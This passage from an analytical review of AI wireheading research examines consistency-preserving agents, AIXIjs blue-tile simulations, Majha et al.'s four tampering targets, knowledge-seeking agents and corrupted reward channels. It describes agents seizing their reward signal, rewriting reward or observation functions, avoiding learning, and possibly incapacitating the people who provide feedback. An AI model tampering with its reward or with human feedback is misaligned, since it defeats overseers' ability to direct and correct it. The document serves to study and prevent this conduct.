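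The remark holds in the neutral position, where the true reward is certain to be 0 and neither change affects it. It fails in the lost position, where a sensor stuck at 0 shows a reward that neither candidate could produce. A swapped sensor would raise the agent's average belief in $u_2$ from 1/3 to 2/3, a predictable shift of the kind the constraint forbids.

The error matters because the swap would be worth 1/3, more than the 0 that the agent gets in the neutral position. If the swap really were CP, the agent would lose on purpose and the theorem would be false. But only the list of permitted tampering is wrong. The theorem still holds because its proof relies only on the definition, and the constrained agent still plays for the neutral position.

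The swap becomes CP in the lost position if the agent gives each candidate a probability of one half, because exchanging two equal probabilities changes nothing. Losing is then worth 0 with or without the swap, so the agent has no incentive either to tamper or to refrain. If it happens to swap the sensor and lose, it observes the true reward of −1 as 1 and becomes certain of $u_2$, the wrong function. If it could then act again, it would correctly predict an observed reward of 1 for losing again with the swapped sensor. Its beliefs about utility would predict the same reward, so the action would be CP and the agent would go on losing.

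Everitt and Hutter recognise that an agent without an incentive to wirehead might still do so by accident, but they answer that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent will not make for nothing. This is a reasonable assumption about rewiring a sensor. They need it for the agent to learn the true utility function, since the agent updates on the observed reward as if it were the inner one. They also argue that changing a signal can never make it more informative, so the agent should prefer an unaltered one. This second argument does not rule out the swap, because the swapped reward makes the agent as certain of one candidate as the unaltered reward would, and an agent that takes its reward at face value cannot tell that the candidate is wrong.

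### The twenty-state experiment

To test the theory, Everitt and Hutter wrote a toy model and published the code as a notebook. The model has 20 states, each a combination of one of five inner states and one of four conditions of the sensor:

- the sensor reports the true reward;
- it reports the true reward with the sign reversed;
- it always reports −3;
- it always reports 3.

Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3, which makes seven. There are ten candidate utility functions, built from the formula

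$$u(s)=c_0+c_1 s+c_2\sin(s+c_2)$$

where $s$ is the number of the state, from −10 to 9, and the program rounds the result to the nearest available reward. Different constants give flat lines, sloping lines, waves and sloping waves. The agent starts with a bias towards simple functions: the first in the list is ten times as probable as the last. Its predictions of reward, $B(r\mid s)$, come from applying the known condition of the sensor in each state to the rewards that the ten functions would give there.

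The experiment compared a reward agent with a CP-VRL agent, each of which could go straight to any state. The CP-VRL agent was not given $C$ and had to work it out from its predictions of reward in two states that it knew to be undeluded.

The reward agent always chose a state where the sensor reported 3, the maximum. The CP-VRL agent recovered $C$ to high precision and chose among the permitted states. Under most settings, only states with an accurate sensor were permitted. The reversed sensor could have been a problem, as the chess example shows, but the starting beliefs were uneven enough that the constraint usually excluded it too.

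One run of the code, in which the agents chose three times, also shows how the CP-VRL agent learns. The reward agent went to a state with a forged reward and received 3 each time. It would have received 3 there whichever function was true, so the reward ruled out none of the ten functions. The CP-VRL agent first went to the permitted state with the highest expected utility, about 0.96, and received a reward of 1. This identified the true function, because only one of the ten gives 1 in that state. The agent then moved to a state where that function gives 2, the highest reward available under an honest sensor, and stayed there. By then the constraint also permitted one state with a reversed sensor, because the true reward there was 0 and reversing 0 leaves it unchanged.

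### What the experiment establishes

The experiment confirms that the calculation works as the theorem predicts, but it gives little evidence about how an agent would behave if it had to discover its sensors for itself.

Both agents knew what the sensor would do in every state, because the program calculated $B(r\mid s)$ from the sensors' actual conditions. They did not have to explore, plan a route or form a model of the world. The reward agent therefore wireheaded without having to discover that it could, and that discovery is the hardest step to justify in Ring and Orseau's argument for AIXI. The CP-VRL agent likewise knew which states to avoid. A learning agent whose model attributes every reward of 1 to a win would predict the same rewards under $B$ and $C$ after tampering, so the constraint would not stop it from tampering.

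The program also built the reward predictions from a weighted mixture of the same ten functions that the agent later used to explain them, so an exact solution for $C$ was bound to exist. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when no weighting of the candidates matches the agent's predictions, which is more likely for a system that learned to predict rewards from data.

The tests compared only two agents. They included neither the unconstrained VRL agent nor a reward agent with access only to the permitted states, which by the earlier argument would have made the same choices as CP-VRL. The comparison can therefore show that the two designs behave differently, but the algebra is needed to show which part of the CP-VRL design is responsible.

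The utility functions were also a poor match for the theory. They depend on a number that is different for each combination of inner state and sensor condition, so tampering changes the true utility of a state as well as the reward the agent observes. In the run above, the function that turned out to be true gives 1 to the agent's first choice and −2 to the same inner state with the sensor stuck at 3. This does not affect the theorem about tampering with evidence, which allows any utility function of the state. But the experiment could not have tested the further result for functions that depend on the inner state alone.

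### Where the agent's beliefs about utility come from

The constraint is appealing in practice because designers can apply it by querying the agent for the probabilities of certain events. They don't need to know which limb movements would damage a sensor, or find where in a neural network the agent stores its beliefs about its sensors. But they do need a $C$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensors are accurate, which the experiment obtained from the two states known to be undeluded.

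In the chess example, suppose the designers know that the sensors are intact in the lost position, and that the agent expects a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Only $u_1$ gives that position −1, so $C(u_1)=2/3$. Similarly, only $u_2$ gives it 1, so $C(u_2)=1/3$. The neutral position could not be used to find these probabilities, because both candidates give it 0.

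Each undeluded state provides one equation per possible reward, with the probabilities of the candidate functions as unknowns. The program solves the equations by least squares, which finds the best approximate solution when no exact one exists. This requires at least $|\mathcal U|/|\mathcal R|$ states, where $|\mathcal U|$ is the number of candidates and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of rewards, so ten candidates and seven rewards require at least two. The experiment uses two states. In the first, four of the ten candidates give a reward of 3, so that state alone cannot separate them. In the second, the same four give 3, 2, 1 and −1.

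The designers must be right about which states are undeluded. Suppose they take the lost position to be undeluded, but the sensor is already stuck at 1. The agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, and the equations give $C(u_2)=1$. Losing with the broken sensor then passes the test, because both distributions predict 1, while losing with a working sensor fails. The agent values losing with the broken sensor at 1 and chooses it.

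Everitt and Hutter suggest running or simulating the agent in situations where designers can be sure that it has not tampered, or using an action such as doing nothing. This is far easier than identifying every form of tampering, and two honest states were enough in the experiment. But the number of honest states needed grows with the number of candidate functions. With a million candidates and seven rewards, the minimum would be about 143,000 states. The paper gives no method for an infinite set of candidates, such as the computable functions that a universal agent would consider.

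They also considered starting from $C$ and constructing $B$ to match. The designer would then have to specify how the sensors change the reward in each state, which they feared would be too hard in most situations. A designer who could do this would not need the constraint, since the agent could maximise the expected inner reward directly.

### Acting more than once

The theorem covers a single action, and Everitt and Hutter list extending it to many actions as the natural next step. A seemingly simpler agent would drop the constraint and maximise the last formula directly, scoring states by the average of the candidate functions. It would choose well in the one-shot case but fail with repeated actions, as the chess example illustrates.

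Suppose the agent has intact sensors and plays three rounds, choosing the neutral position or the lost one in each. If it loses the first round, it earns −1/3 on average in that round and learns which candidate is true. With probability 1/3 it learns that its designers want it to lose, and it then earns 1 in each of the two remaining rounds. Its expected total is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 0 if it never loses.

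An agent that scored every round by its original beliefs would value each loss at −1/3 and never try losing. An agent that updated its beliefs after each round but planned with its present ones would be worse. It would expect its later self to lose two rounds if it learned that $u_2$ is true. By its present beliefs each of those losses is worth −1/3, so it would value the prospect of learning at 1/3 × (−2/3) = −2/9. It would prefer not to learn, and if it could rewrite its own program, it might remove its ability to do so.

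CP-VRL avoids this problem because it scores each state by the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward, so it counts what it learns as a gain. But nobody had shown that the constraint still removes the incentive to tamper when the agent can plan a series of actions. Tampering that is harmless now might have effects later. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, but while it stays stuck, the lost position fails the test, and so would a winning one. The agent can then only keep the game neutral until it repairs the sensor.

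### How strict the test can be

The CP condition applies to every state that the action might lead to, however unlikely. This is hard for a universal agent to satisfy, because it gives some probability to almost anything a program could produce. Even an honest action would violate the condition if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a stuck sensor. The theorem assumes that at least one CP action exists, but an agent like AIXI might have none.

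Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could instead hold only on average over states. In the one-shot model it could, provided that some candidate allows each reward the agent might see. An action's value is then its expected reward, which depends only on the overall probability of each reward. The agent could still end up in a state where its sensors mislead it, but it would gain nothing by going there. The averaged condition would usually still rule out the honest move with a tiny risk of a stuck sensor, because that risk slightly changes the average.

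A tolerance would do so, and the experiment's code already used one, accepting a state if $B$ and $C$ differ by no more than 0.01 for each reward. With rewards from −3 to 3, these differences can raise the expected reward by at most 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.12. The remaining incentive is therefore small for a single action, but an agent that acts many times could collect it each time. The paper leaves open how sensitive its results are to such approximations.

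In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers people's goals from what they do. In apprenticeship learning, it can also ask them what it should do. Both kinds of agent could manipulate what they see so as to learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy, and Everitt and Hutter expected that the constraint could be adapted to them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out the same problem in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent optimises the human feedback it receives, so it might manipulate the person who provides it.

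### The verdict two years later

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) generalized the constraint into what it called a corruption test. The new setting allows many actions and any kind of data from people, not only a reward. A separate part of the agent, the reward predictor, learns from these data what people value. The test permits a policy only if, for every possible reward function, the predictor's current belief in that function equals the belief the agent expects the predictor to have later under that policy.

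They concluded that, under some assumptions, such a test removes the agent's direct incentive to corrupt its data, meaning its incentive to mislead the reward predictor into giving high rewards. This partly achieves the extension to many actions that the 2016 paper had left open. But they distinguished this from an indirect incentive, in which the agent corrupts the data for some other reason, such as the observations that a policy brings. The corrupted data can then teach the predictor to favour the same policy again. They judged that the 2016 work had described something like the direct incentive but had not developed the distinction as fully.

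Everitt and Hutter also worried that in some cases no policy might pass the test. This can happen when the agent predicts so well that it knows what its reward predictor will learn. Suppose the chess agent has read the rules and is certain that the judge will give −1 for a loss, but its separate beliefs about utility still give $u_2$ a probability of 1/3. Then $B$ predicts −1 with certainty and $C$ predicts it with probability 2/3, so even an honest loss fails the test. The consistency assumption had excluded this case in 2016. As a partial remedy, Everitt and Hutter suggested comparing the expected belief with what the agent would expect under some default policy, instead of with its present belief.

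Other designs in the report do not need the corruption test. One is a Bayesian agent with a single set of beliefs about both the world and the true reward function. It cannot expect its own beliefs to shift in a particular direction, so every policy passes the test automatically. Such an agent is harder to build from separate parts, and exact Bayesian reasoning is usually infeasible. The corruption test allows separate parts, but each must still reason by Bayes' rule, and Everitt and Hutter thought it unclear which design would be easier to build. Another design judges plans by the data the agent would have received under a default policy, which the agent's actual choices cannot influence. They found that this also removes the direct incentive, but it requires extra computation and depends on a well-chosen default.

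The report is less favourable to agents that judge the future by their present beliefs about reward and ignore what they will learn. If such an agent understands that its actions can change its own program, it may try to stop new data from reaching its reward predictor, for example by incapacitating the people who provide the data.

All these designs have a problem that the 2016 theorem does not address. If the only data are rewards, the agent cannot tell a good state from a bad one whose corrupted reward makes it look good, because both produce the same observations. An agent with no wish to tamper may then prefer a corrupted state because it believes the reward it saw there.

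## Browser simulations of AIXI-like agents (2017 to 2019)

Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a browser simulation of AIXI-like agents, for a master's thesis he finished in October 2016, and presented it with Leike and Hutter at a conference in 2017. In one demonstration, a tile in a maze lets the agent take over its own reward signal. The agent has to walk to the tile, and it plans the walk with a Monte Carlo search that looks only a few steps ahead. The reward agent in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 experiment, by contrast, could go straight to any state, including one with a forged reward. In another AIXIjs demonstration, a tile produces random noise, which tests the kind of agent that Ring and Orseau expected to resist delusion.

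### The maze and what the agent knows about it

The maze is a square grid, usually 10 by 10, and the agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it moves one tile up, down, left or right, or stands still. One tile holds a reward dispenser.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving to an empty tile, or standing on one | −1 |
| Walking into a wall | −5 |
| Standing on the dispenser | 100 with probability 0.75, otherwise −1 |

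In the conference paper, Aslanides and colleagues set the wall penalty at −10 instead of −5. The dispenser gives an average reward of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1 = 74.75 per step, so an agent that cannot tamper does best by finding it and staying there.

The agent sees only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, and the agent can recognise it only by standing on it and receiving a reward. In the standard version, the agent knows everything about the environment except which tile holds the dispenser. It starts with one model for each tile that isn't a wall, and gives each model the same probability.

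Each step the agent spends on a tile without a payout divides the raw weight of the model that puts the dispenser there by four. An agent that is 50% sure the dispenser is on a tile is 20% sure after one such step and less than 1% sure after four. A single reward of 100 eliminates all the other models, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

Aslanides also wrote a version in which the agent does not know the layout and has separate beliefs about each tile. This agent learns nothing about unvisited tiles when it finds a dispenser, so it has a reason to keep exploring.

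At the usual settings, the program simulates 600 futures of six steps each for every decision. It updates up to 100 models at each step, or up to 360,000 updates per decision. A typical run of 200 steps took about ten seconds on Aslanides's desktop computer. Larger mazes and longer horizons quickly make the program too slow for a browser demonstration.

### A tile that rewrites the reward

The wireheading demonstration adds a blue tile to the maze. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward is $2^{53}-1$ (about $9\times10^{15}$), wherever the agent goes. This is JavaScript's largest "safe" integer, the limit up to which every whole number can be represented exactly.

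In the run that Aslanides illustrates, the agent first searches for the dispenser. When the blue tile comes within its horizon of six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. From then on, every action earns the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

A short calculation explains the sudden change. Let $R$ be the altered reward, $m$ the horizon and $d$ the number of steps to the blue tile. Suppose that the tile takes effect as soon as the agent arrives. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the best plan that visits the tile is worth

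$$V(d)=-(d-1)+(m-d+1)\,R\qquad\text{if } d\le m$$

The agent gets a reward of $-1$ for each step on the way to the tile and $R$ for every step from its arrival to the horizon. If $d$ is greater than $m$, no plan of $m$ steps reaches the tile, so the tile adds nothing to the value of any plan.

| Steps to the tile | Value of going, with a horizon of six |
|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4\times10^{16}$ |
| 3 | $3.6\times10^{16}$ |
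| 6 | $9.0\times10^{15}$ |
| 7 | The tile is out of sight |

An honest agent can expect at most 448.5 over six steps, even if it starts on the dispenser. An agent six steps from the blue tile therefore expects about 20 trillion times as much from going to the tile. An agent seven steps away behaves exactly as if the tile did not exist.

### How the search can miss the tile

This calculation gives the value of the best plan, but the agent has to find that plan by sampling. If the blue tile lies at the end of a corridor six steps long, only one of the $5^6=15{,}625$ possible sequences of six moves reaches it. A planner that chose moves at random would include that sequence in 600 samples only about 4% of the time. If the tile were three steps across and three steps down in open space, 20 sequences would reach it, and the chance would rise to 54%. If it were three steps along the corridor, the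 chance would be over 99%.

The real planner does better than a random one because it returns to moves that have done well. It also needs only one of its 600 imagined futures to reach the blue tile. The average value of that future's first move is then at least $R/600$, or $1.5\times10^{13}$, which is far more than any plan could earn without the tile. The agent takes that move, which brings it one step closer to the tile and makes the next search easier.

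Aslanides measured the effect of the horizon in a simpler environment called a "chain", where the agent can take a small reward of 4 at any time or collect 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row. An agent that knew the environment found the better plan with a horizon of at least six steps and failed with a shorter one. The result also depended on $C$, the constant that controls how often the planner tries moves it has rarely tried. At 0.01, the planner chose the small reward. Between 0.05 and 0.5, it reliably found the large one, but at 1 or above it did so only some of the time. The usual values of $C$ in AIXIjs, 1 and $\sqrt2$, are therefore unreliable in this test.

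Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, used the same chain to study agents that weight future rewards in other ways. One agent became more far-sighted as it aged, taking the small reward at first and the large one later. Such an agent might spend a long time ignoring a distant opportunity to tamper and then pursue it, so its good behaviour early on would be weak evidence of what it does later.

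However, the discounting in that experiment does not seem strong enough to explain why the agent started with the small reward. By the published formula, the large reward is worth about 140 to a new agent, while seven small ones are worth about 10 in total. With $C$ set to 0.001, the planner may have failed to find the longer plan. Lamont and colleagues say that their results depend on suitable planner settings.

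### The effect of an enormous payoff

In Ring and Orseau's setting, where reward cannot exceed 1, how likely the delusion box is to work and how much reward a failed attempt loses both matter. In AIXIjs, the altered reward is so large that neither makes much difference.

Suppose the agent is standing on the dispenser with six steps to plan, and the blue tile is next to it. If it stays, it expects a total reward of 448.5. If it steps onto the blue tile and nothing happens, it loses 1, steps back and collects from the dispenser for the remaining five steps, for an expected total of 372.75. A failed attempt lowers its expected reward by 75.75. The minimum probability of success that makes the attempt worthwhile depends on the reward from the blue tile.

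| Reward per step after tampering | Gain if it works | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the most the dispenser pays | 151.5 | 1/3 |
| $9\times10^{15}$ | $5.4\times10^{16}$ | About one in 700 trillion |

With a payoff of 100, an agent that thinks the blue tile has a 20% chance of working stays on the dispenser. The payoff in the demonstration is so large that the agent would go to the tile despite almost any doubt that it works.

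Even a dogmatic prior would have trouble keeping the agent off the blue tile. AIXIjs separately demonstrates Leike and Hutter's result with an agent that is 99% sure the tiles next to it are traps. A trap gives a reward of −5 per step forever, while waiting gives −1 per step. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in its corner for the whole run. Over six steps, moving to a neighbouring tile is worth at best 0.99 × (−30) + 0.01 × 448.5, or about −25, while waiting is worth −6. If that tile were the blue one, the remaining 1% chance would be worth $5.4\times10^{14}$, and the agent would move there. A prior could keep this agent away only by giving the tile a chance of less than about four in $10^{16}$ of working. Leike and Hutter's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes a fixed range of rewards.

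The large altered reward makes the demonstration easy to follow, but a poor test of how strong the incentive to tamper has to be. AIXIjs normally gives each agent the lowest and highest possible reward in advance, and an altered reward of 100 would have stayed within that range. A simulation that kept to this range would have been closer to the delusion box, and could have shown an agent weighing tampering against honest work.

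### What the agent knows about the blue tile

The demonstration would support Ring and Orseau's claim about learning agents only if the agent discovered what the blue tile does. The agent's behaviour in the Aslanides run implies that it already knew, because it turned towards the tile before it had ever stepped on it. It would have had no reason to do that if it took the tile for an ordinary one.

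The standard way of building the agent's models leads to the same conclusion. The program makes each model by copying the maze with all its settings and putting the dispenser on a different tile, so the agent is unsure only of the dispenser's location. If the demonstration builds its models this way, the agent assigns probability 1 to the blue tile's effect. In Ring and Orseau's terms, it is then an informed agent with respect to tampering, and their argument was already a proof for the informed reward agent.

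An agent without the blue tile in its models could still step on it by accident and receive a reward of $9\times10^{15}$, to which all its models assign zero probability. Bayes' rule would then divide by zero, and the agent could not learn anything from the event. To simulate an agent discovering what the tile does, a programmer would have to include some models in which the tile is harmless and others in which it is not. This is possible in AIXIjs, which already handles uncertainty about the dispenser in the same way.

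The thesis gives no success rate for the wireheading demonstration. It shows only two pictures from a run, one before the agent reaches the tile and one after. In most of his other experiments, Aslanides averaged the results of 50 runs, which often varied widely. He had the tools to do the same here, since his documentation describes a command that repeats any demonstration and saves the results. The conference paper does not include the wireheading experiment. The demonstration shows that an approximate reward agent with the right model can find and take an opportunity to wirehead, but not how often it does.

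### Four kinds of tampering

Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration in 2019. They wanted to distinguish the parts of itself that an agent could tamper with, and they drew causal diagrams to predict which ones it would have a reason to change. Each node in these diagrams is a part of the agent or the world, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second.

Their simplest diagram has an arrow from the agent's action to the state of the world, and arrows from the state to the observation and the reward. The designer intends the agent to influence its reward only through the state. But a physical agent may also be able to act directly on the reward signal or the observation signal, which adds two unintended arrows. The agent has a reason to use one of these only if it leads to the reward or to something that affects the reward. In this diagram the observation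 does not affect the reward, so the agent has a reason to alter the reward signal but not the observation signal.

A more detailed diagram adds the designer, who writes two functions before the agent starts. The reward function determines the reward for each state, and the observation function determines what the agent's sensors show in each state. In this diagram, the agent may also be able to rewrite these functions. Rewriting the reward function would raise the agent's reward, but rewriting the observation function would not.

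This changes if the reward depends on the agent's observations, as it does for a cleaning robot that scores the picture from its own camera. Majha and colleagues consider this the realistic case. Here the diagram has an arrow from the observation to the reward, and the agent also has a reason to alter the observation signal and the observation function.

They built a version of the blue tile for each of the four targets.

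| What the tile changes | Effect in the simulation | Equivalent for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every later reward is the largest safe integer | Overwriting the score as it arrives |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum reward | Rewriting the program that gives the score |
| Observation signal | The agent appears to be surrounded by dispensers wherever it goes | Replacing each picture as it arrives |
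| Observation function | Every tile appears to contain a dispenser | Altering the camera so that every room looks clean |

The agent wireheaded with all four. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Majha and colleagues say that the agents sometimes missed the opportunity because their computing power was limited, but found it consistently once the horizon was long enough.

The size of the grid helps explain the misses. In a grid without walls, 28 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner, including the corner itself. That is more than half of a 7 by 7 grid but only 7% of a 20 by 20 one. In the larger grid, an agent with a six-step horizon usually has to come across the blue tile while looking for something else.

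The number of possible plans grows fivefold with every step added to the horizon. Aslanides found that a longer horizon did little for an agent looking for the ordinary dispenser, because the planner needed many more samples to use it. But if the blue tile gives a reward equal to the largest safe integer, a longer horizon may help even a poor planner. Longer simulated futures reach the tile more often, and reaching it once is enough to outweigh everything else. Majha and colleagues observed a change when they increased the horizon, but they do not report the horizon lengths, the number of samples or runs, or how often the agents wireheaded, so readers cannot tell at what length the change occurred.

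The four variants also provide less independent evidence than four distinct variants would. A tile that fixes the reward signal at the maximum and a tile that makes the reward function return the maximum are equivalent for the planner, because both produce the same rewards after the same steps. The same is probably true of the two tiles that change observations. The difference between a signal and a function would matter in a machine where one was easier to reach than the other, or where the designers could repair one of them, but the maze has neither feature.

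A more informative test would have used cases where the diagrams predict that the agent will not tamper. For instance, an agent whose reward does not depend on its observations should have no reason to visit a tile that replaces them. It might even avoid that tile, because it needs accurate observations to find the dispenser. Apart from a run in a maze without a blue tile, where the agent cannot tamper, Majha and colleagues report simulations only for cases where they expected wireheading.

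As far as Majha and colleagues knew, Aslanides's demonstration was the only earlier experiment to check theoretical predictions about wireheading. They overlooked a 2017 AIXIjs demonstration of agents with corrupted rewards and Everitt and Hutter's twenty-state test, which came with a 2016 paper that they cite. The twenty-state test compared a reward agent with one designed not to wirehead, which neither the original blue-tile demonstration nor its four variants did.

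### When an agent counts as vulnerable

Majha and colleagues also proposed a formal definition of vulnerability to wireheading, based on what an agent does rather than how it represents its reward. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect something else in the diagram, such as the reward signal. AIXI is dualistic in this sense.

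Let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the set of policies of the dualistic agent in environment $q$, and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set of policies of the partially embedded one. An environment is "non-simple" if neither set contains every possible policy. The definitions are then:

- A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if $\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$ in every non-simple environment.
- It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common in any non-simple environment.

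A strongly vulnerable agent is meant to be one that always wireheads, while a merely vulnerable agent may do so only sometimes. In the maze, the dualistic agent walks to the dispenser and stays there, but a partially embedded agent with a long enough horizon walks to the blue tile instead. Majha and colleagues say they do not know how to tell in general whether an agent is strongly vulnerable or merely vulnerable.

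The definitions require a difference in *every* non-simple environment, which seems too strict. If the blue tile fixed every later reward at −5, an agent could change its reward signal by reaching the tile but would have no reason to. It would make the same choices as the dualistic agent, and by the definition this one environment would be enough to show that it is not vulnerable. The agent in the original demonstration would then not count as vulnerable, even though it goes straight to the tile that gives a reward of $9\times10^{15}$.

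This assumes that the sets contain the policies an agent would choose, which fits the paper's description of vulnerable agents as ones that choose to behave differently. If the sets contained every policy open to an agent, the definition would describe only what the agent could do.

Majha and colleagues point out that the definition can also count useful changes as wireheading. An agent might improve its observation function, for example by cleaning a dirty camera lens, and so collect better data. It would then behave differently from an agent that could not touch the lens. Forbidding all such changes would make the agent more predictable but less able to improve itself. Comparing the agent with a dualistic one shows that it has acted on its own parts, but the designer still has to judge whether the change was good.

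### Three ways to value knowledge

The agents in the wireheading demonstrations all maximise reward. AIXIjs also contains three agents that seek knowledge instead, and the program needs only a different utility function to turn a reward agent into any of them. For an observation and reward $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, the utilities are

$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

$$u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

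$$u_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{Ent}\bigl(w(\cdot\mid h)\bigr)-\mathrm{Ent}\bigl(w(\cdot\mid hae)\bigr)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's weighted prediction, and $w(\cdot\mid h)$ gives the weights of its candidate models after history $h$. The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu$ measures in bits how unsure the agent is about which model $\nu$ is true. The entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 6 when 64 models are equally likely.

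Aslanides and colleagues call the Square and Shannon agents, which both gain from improbable observations, entropy-seeking. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) agent gains only from learning, and before it acts its expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{KL}}]=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

where the entropies on the right measure how unpredictable the next observation is, according to the weighted average and according to each model separately. The subtraction removes the part of the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which model was true. What is left is the part that the agent can resolve by learning.

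An agent in the maze might step on a tile that it knows to be empty, one that it thinks has a 10% chance of holding the dispenser, one that it knows to hold the dispenser, or one that shows one of 16 patterns at random, each equally likely. The expected utility of a single step on each is as follows.

| Tile | Square | Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be empty | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of a dispenser | −0.86 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
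| Known dispenser | −0.63 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Random patterns | −0.06 | 4 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents like the random tile best and the known dispenser second best, although they can learn nothing from either. The KL agent gains only from the tile whose contents it doesn't know.

### The noise test

To show this difference, Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produces random observations from a set so large that each one is less likely than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere in the maze. The Square and Shannon agents went to the tile and watched it for the rest of the run. The KL agent ignored the noise and explored the maze normally.

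The dispenser is also a weak source of noise, since it gives a reward only three times in four. Aslanides therefore saw a milder version of the same effect in an ordinary maze without the noisy tile. The figures below are the average share of the maze each agent had explored after 200 steps, over 50 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Agent | Knows the layout | Learns about each tile separately |
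|---|---|---|
| KL | 77% (21) | 99% (1) |
| Square | 66% (27) | 87% (8) |
| Shannon | 66% (30) | 73% (10) |

In the version where the agent knows the layout, finding the dispenser leaves it knowing everything about the maze and able to predict everything except the dispenser's noise. The Square and Shannon agents stay there for the noise. The KL agent expects to learn nothing from any action, so it chooses at random and wanders into some unexplored parts of the maze. This is why it does only slightly better than the others. The results vary so much because an agent that finds the dispenser early does little deliberate exploration.

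When the agent has separate beliefs about each tile, finding the dispenser leaves it uncertain about the other tiles. The KL agent then explores nearly the whole maze, clearly more than the other two agents.

The Shannon agent's poor result in this version may be due more to the planner than to its utility function. The planner has to divide estimated values by the range of possible utilities, but $-\log_2\xi$ has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one and used 1,000 bits. An observation worth 4 bits then counts for only 0.004, which is tiny next to the bonus for trying something new, so the planner can barely distinguish good plans from bad ones.

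The experiments also produced a result that Aslanides could not explain. In the standard maze, both entropy-seeking agents earned more reward than the reward-maximising agent. The dispenser was the maze's only source of both noise and reward, so an agent that stayed there for the noise also collected the reward. But an ideal reward agent with the same models and starting beliefs should still have done at least as well. Aslanides gave the reward-maximising agent's planner 2,000 samples instead of 600 and got a similar result. He also thought a bug was implausible, since the agents differed in one line of code.

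This anomaly is a reason to be cautious about results from AIXIjs. The theory describes how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave, and here the approximation of that agent fell short at what it was designed to do. The wireheading result is probably unaffected, because a reward of $9\times10^{15}$ is large enough to outweigh a planning error. A comparison of agents with similar incentives would be much less reliable.

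### What the noise test means for the 2011 claim

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker most resembles the Square agent, which suggests that it would have stayed at the noisy tile. They avoid this outcome by assuming that every candidate environment is deterministic, so each model gives the next observation a probability of either 0 or 1. The weighted prediction $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$ can then be between 0 and 1 only if the models disagree, so anything surprising must also be informative. Orseau proved that in deterministic environments the Square and Shannon agents become optimal over time by their own standards.

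When a model can include chance, the Square and Shannon agents pursue surprises that teach them nothing. The noise test gives practical support to Hibbard's objection about random boxes and to the remedy that Orseau and his colleagues proposed. The claim that knowledge-seekers resist delusion holds only if the world is deterministic or the agent is the KL type.

But the noisy tile differs from a delusion box because it is a place in the maze that leaves the agent's senses unchanged when the agent walks away. The agent never has to choose between seeing the world and replacing what it sees, the choice at the centre of Ring and Orseau's argument. The blue tile comes closer to offering that choice because it permanently replaces part of what the agent receives. Neither Aslanides nor Majha and colleagues report a simulation of a knowledge-seeker in a maze with a blue tile.

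The definitions suggest that the KL agent would avoid the blue tile while it still has something to learn. In the standard maze, only the reward distinguishes the dispenser from an empty tile. After a visit to the blue tile, all rewards would be the same, and the agent could never learn where the dispenser was. If the dispenser were equally likely to be in any of 64 locations at the start, the agent would give up 6 bits of information by visiting the blue tile.

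After the agent finds the dispenser, it has nothing more to learn and every action has the same value. It then moves at random and may eventually step onto the blue tile. It would have no incentive to tamper with its reward or to avoid the tile.

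## Agents facing a corrupted reward signal (2017)

In the blue-tile maze, the agent's models most likely already included the tile's effect. A real agent might instead receive a high reward and have to decide whether to believe it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out how well any agent could do in that position. They proved that no agent can do well without further assumptions, analysed two remedies, and tested one in AIXIjs.

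### True reward, observed reward and regret

Everitt and colleagues replaced AIXI's very general environments with Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Their corrupt reward version has two reward functions instead of one:

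- The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good state $s$ is by the designers' standards.
- The observed reward $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$ is what the agent receives. The corruption function $C_s$ determines what happens to a true reward in state $s$.

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. When $s$ is the shower, $C_s$ turns every reward into 1, but it leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. $C_s$ plays the same role as the self-delusion function $d_s$ in value reinforcement learning (VRL).

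This definition covers more than wireheading. Another example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race. Nobody tampered with a sensor, but the observed reward was high while the true reward was low. In both cases the error is systematic. The shower returns 1 every time, so the error doesn't average out over many visits as noise would.

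Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment:

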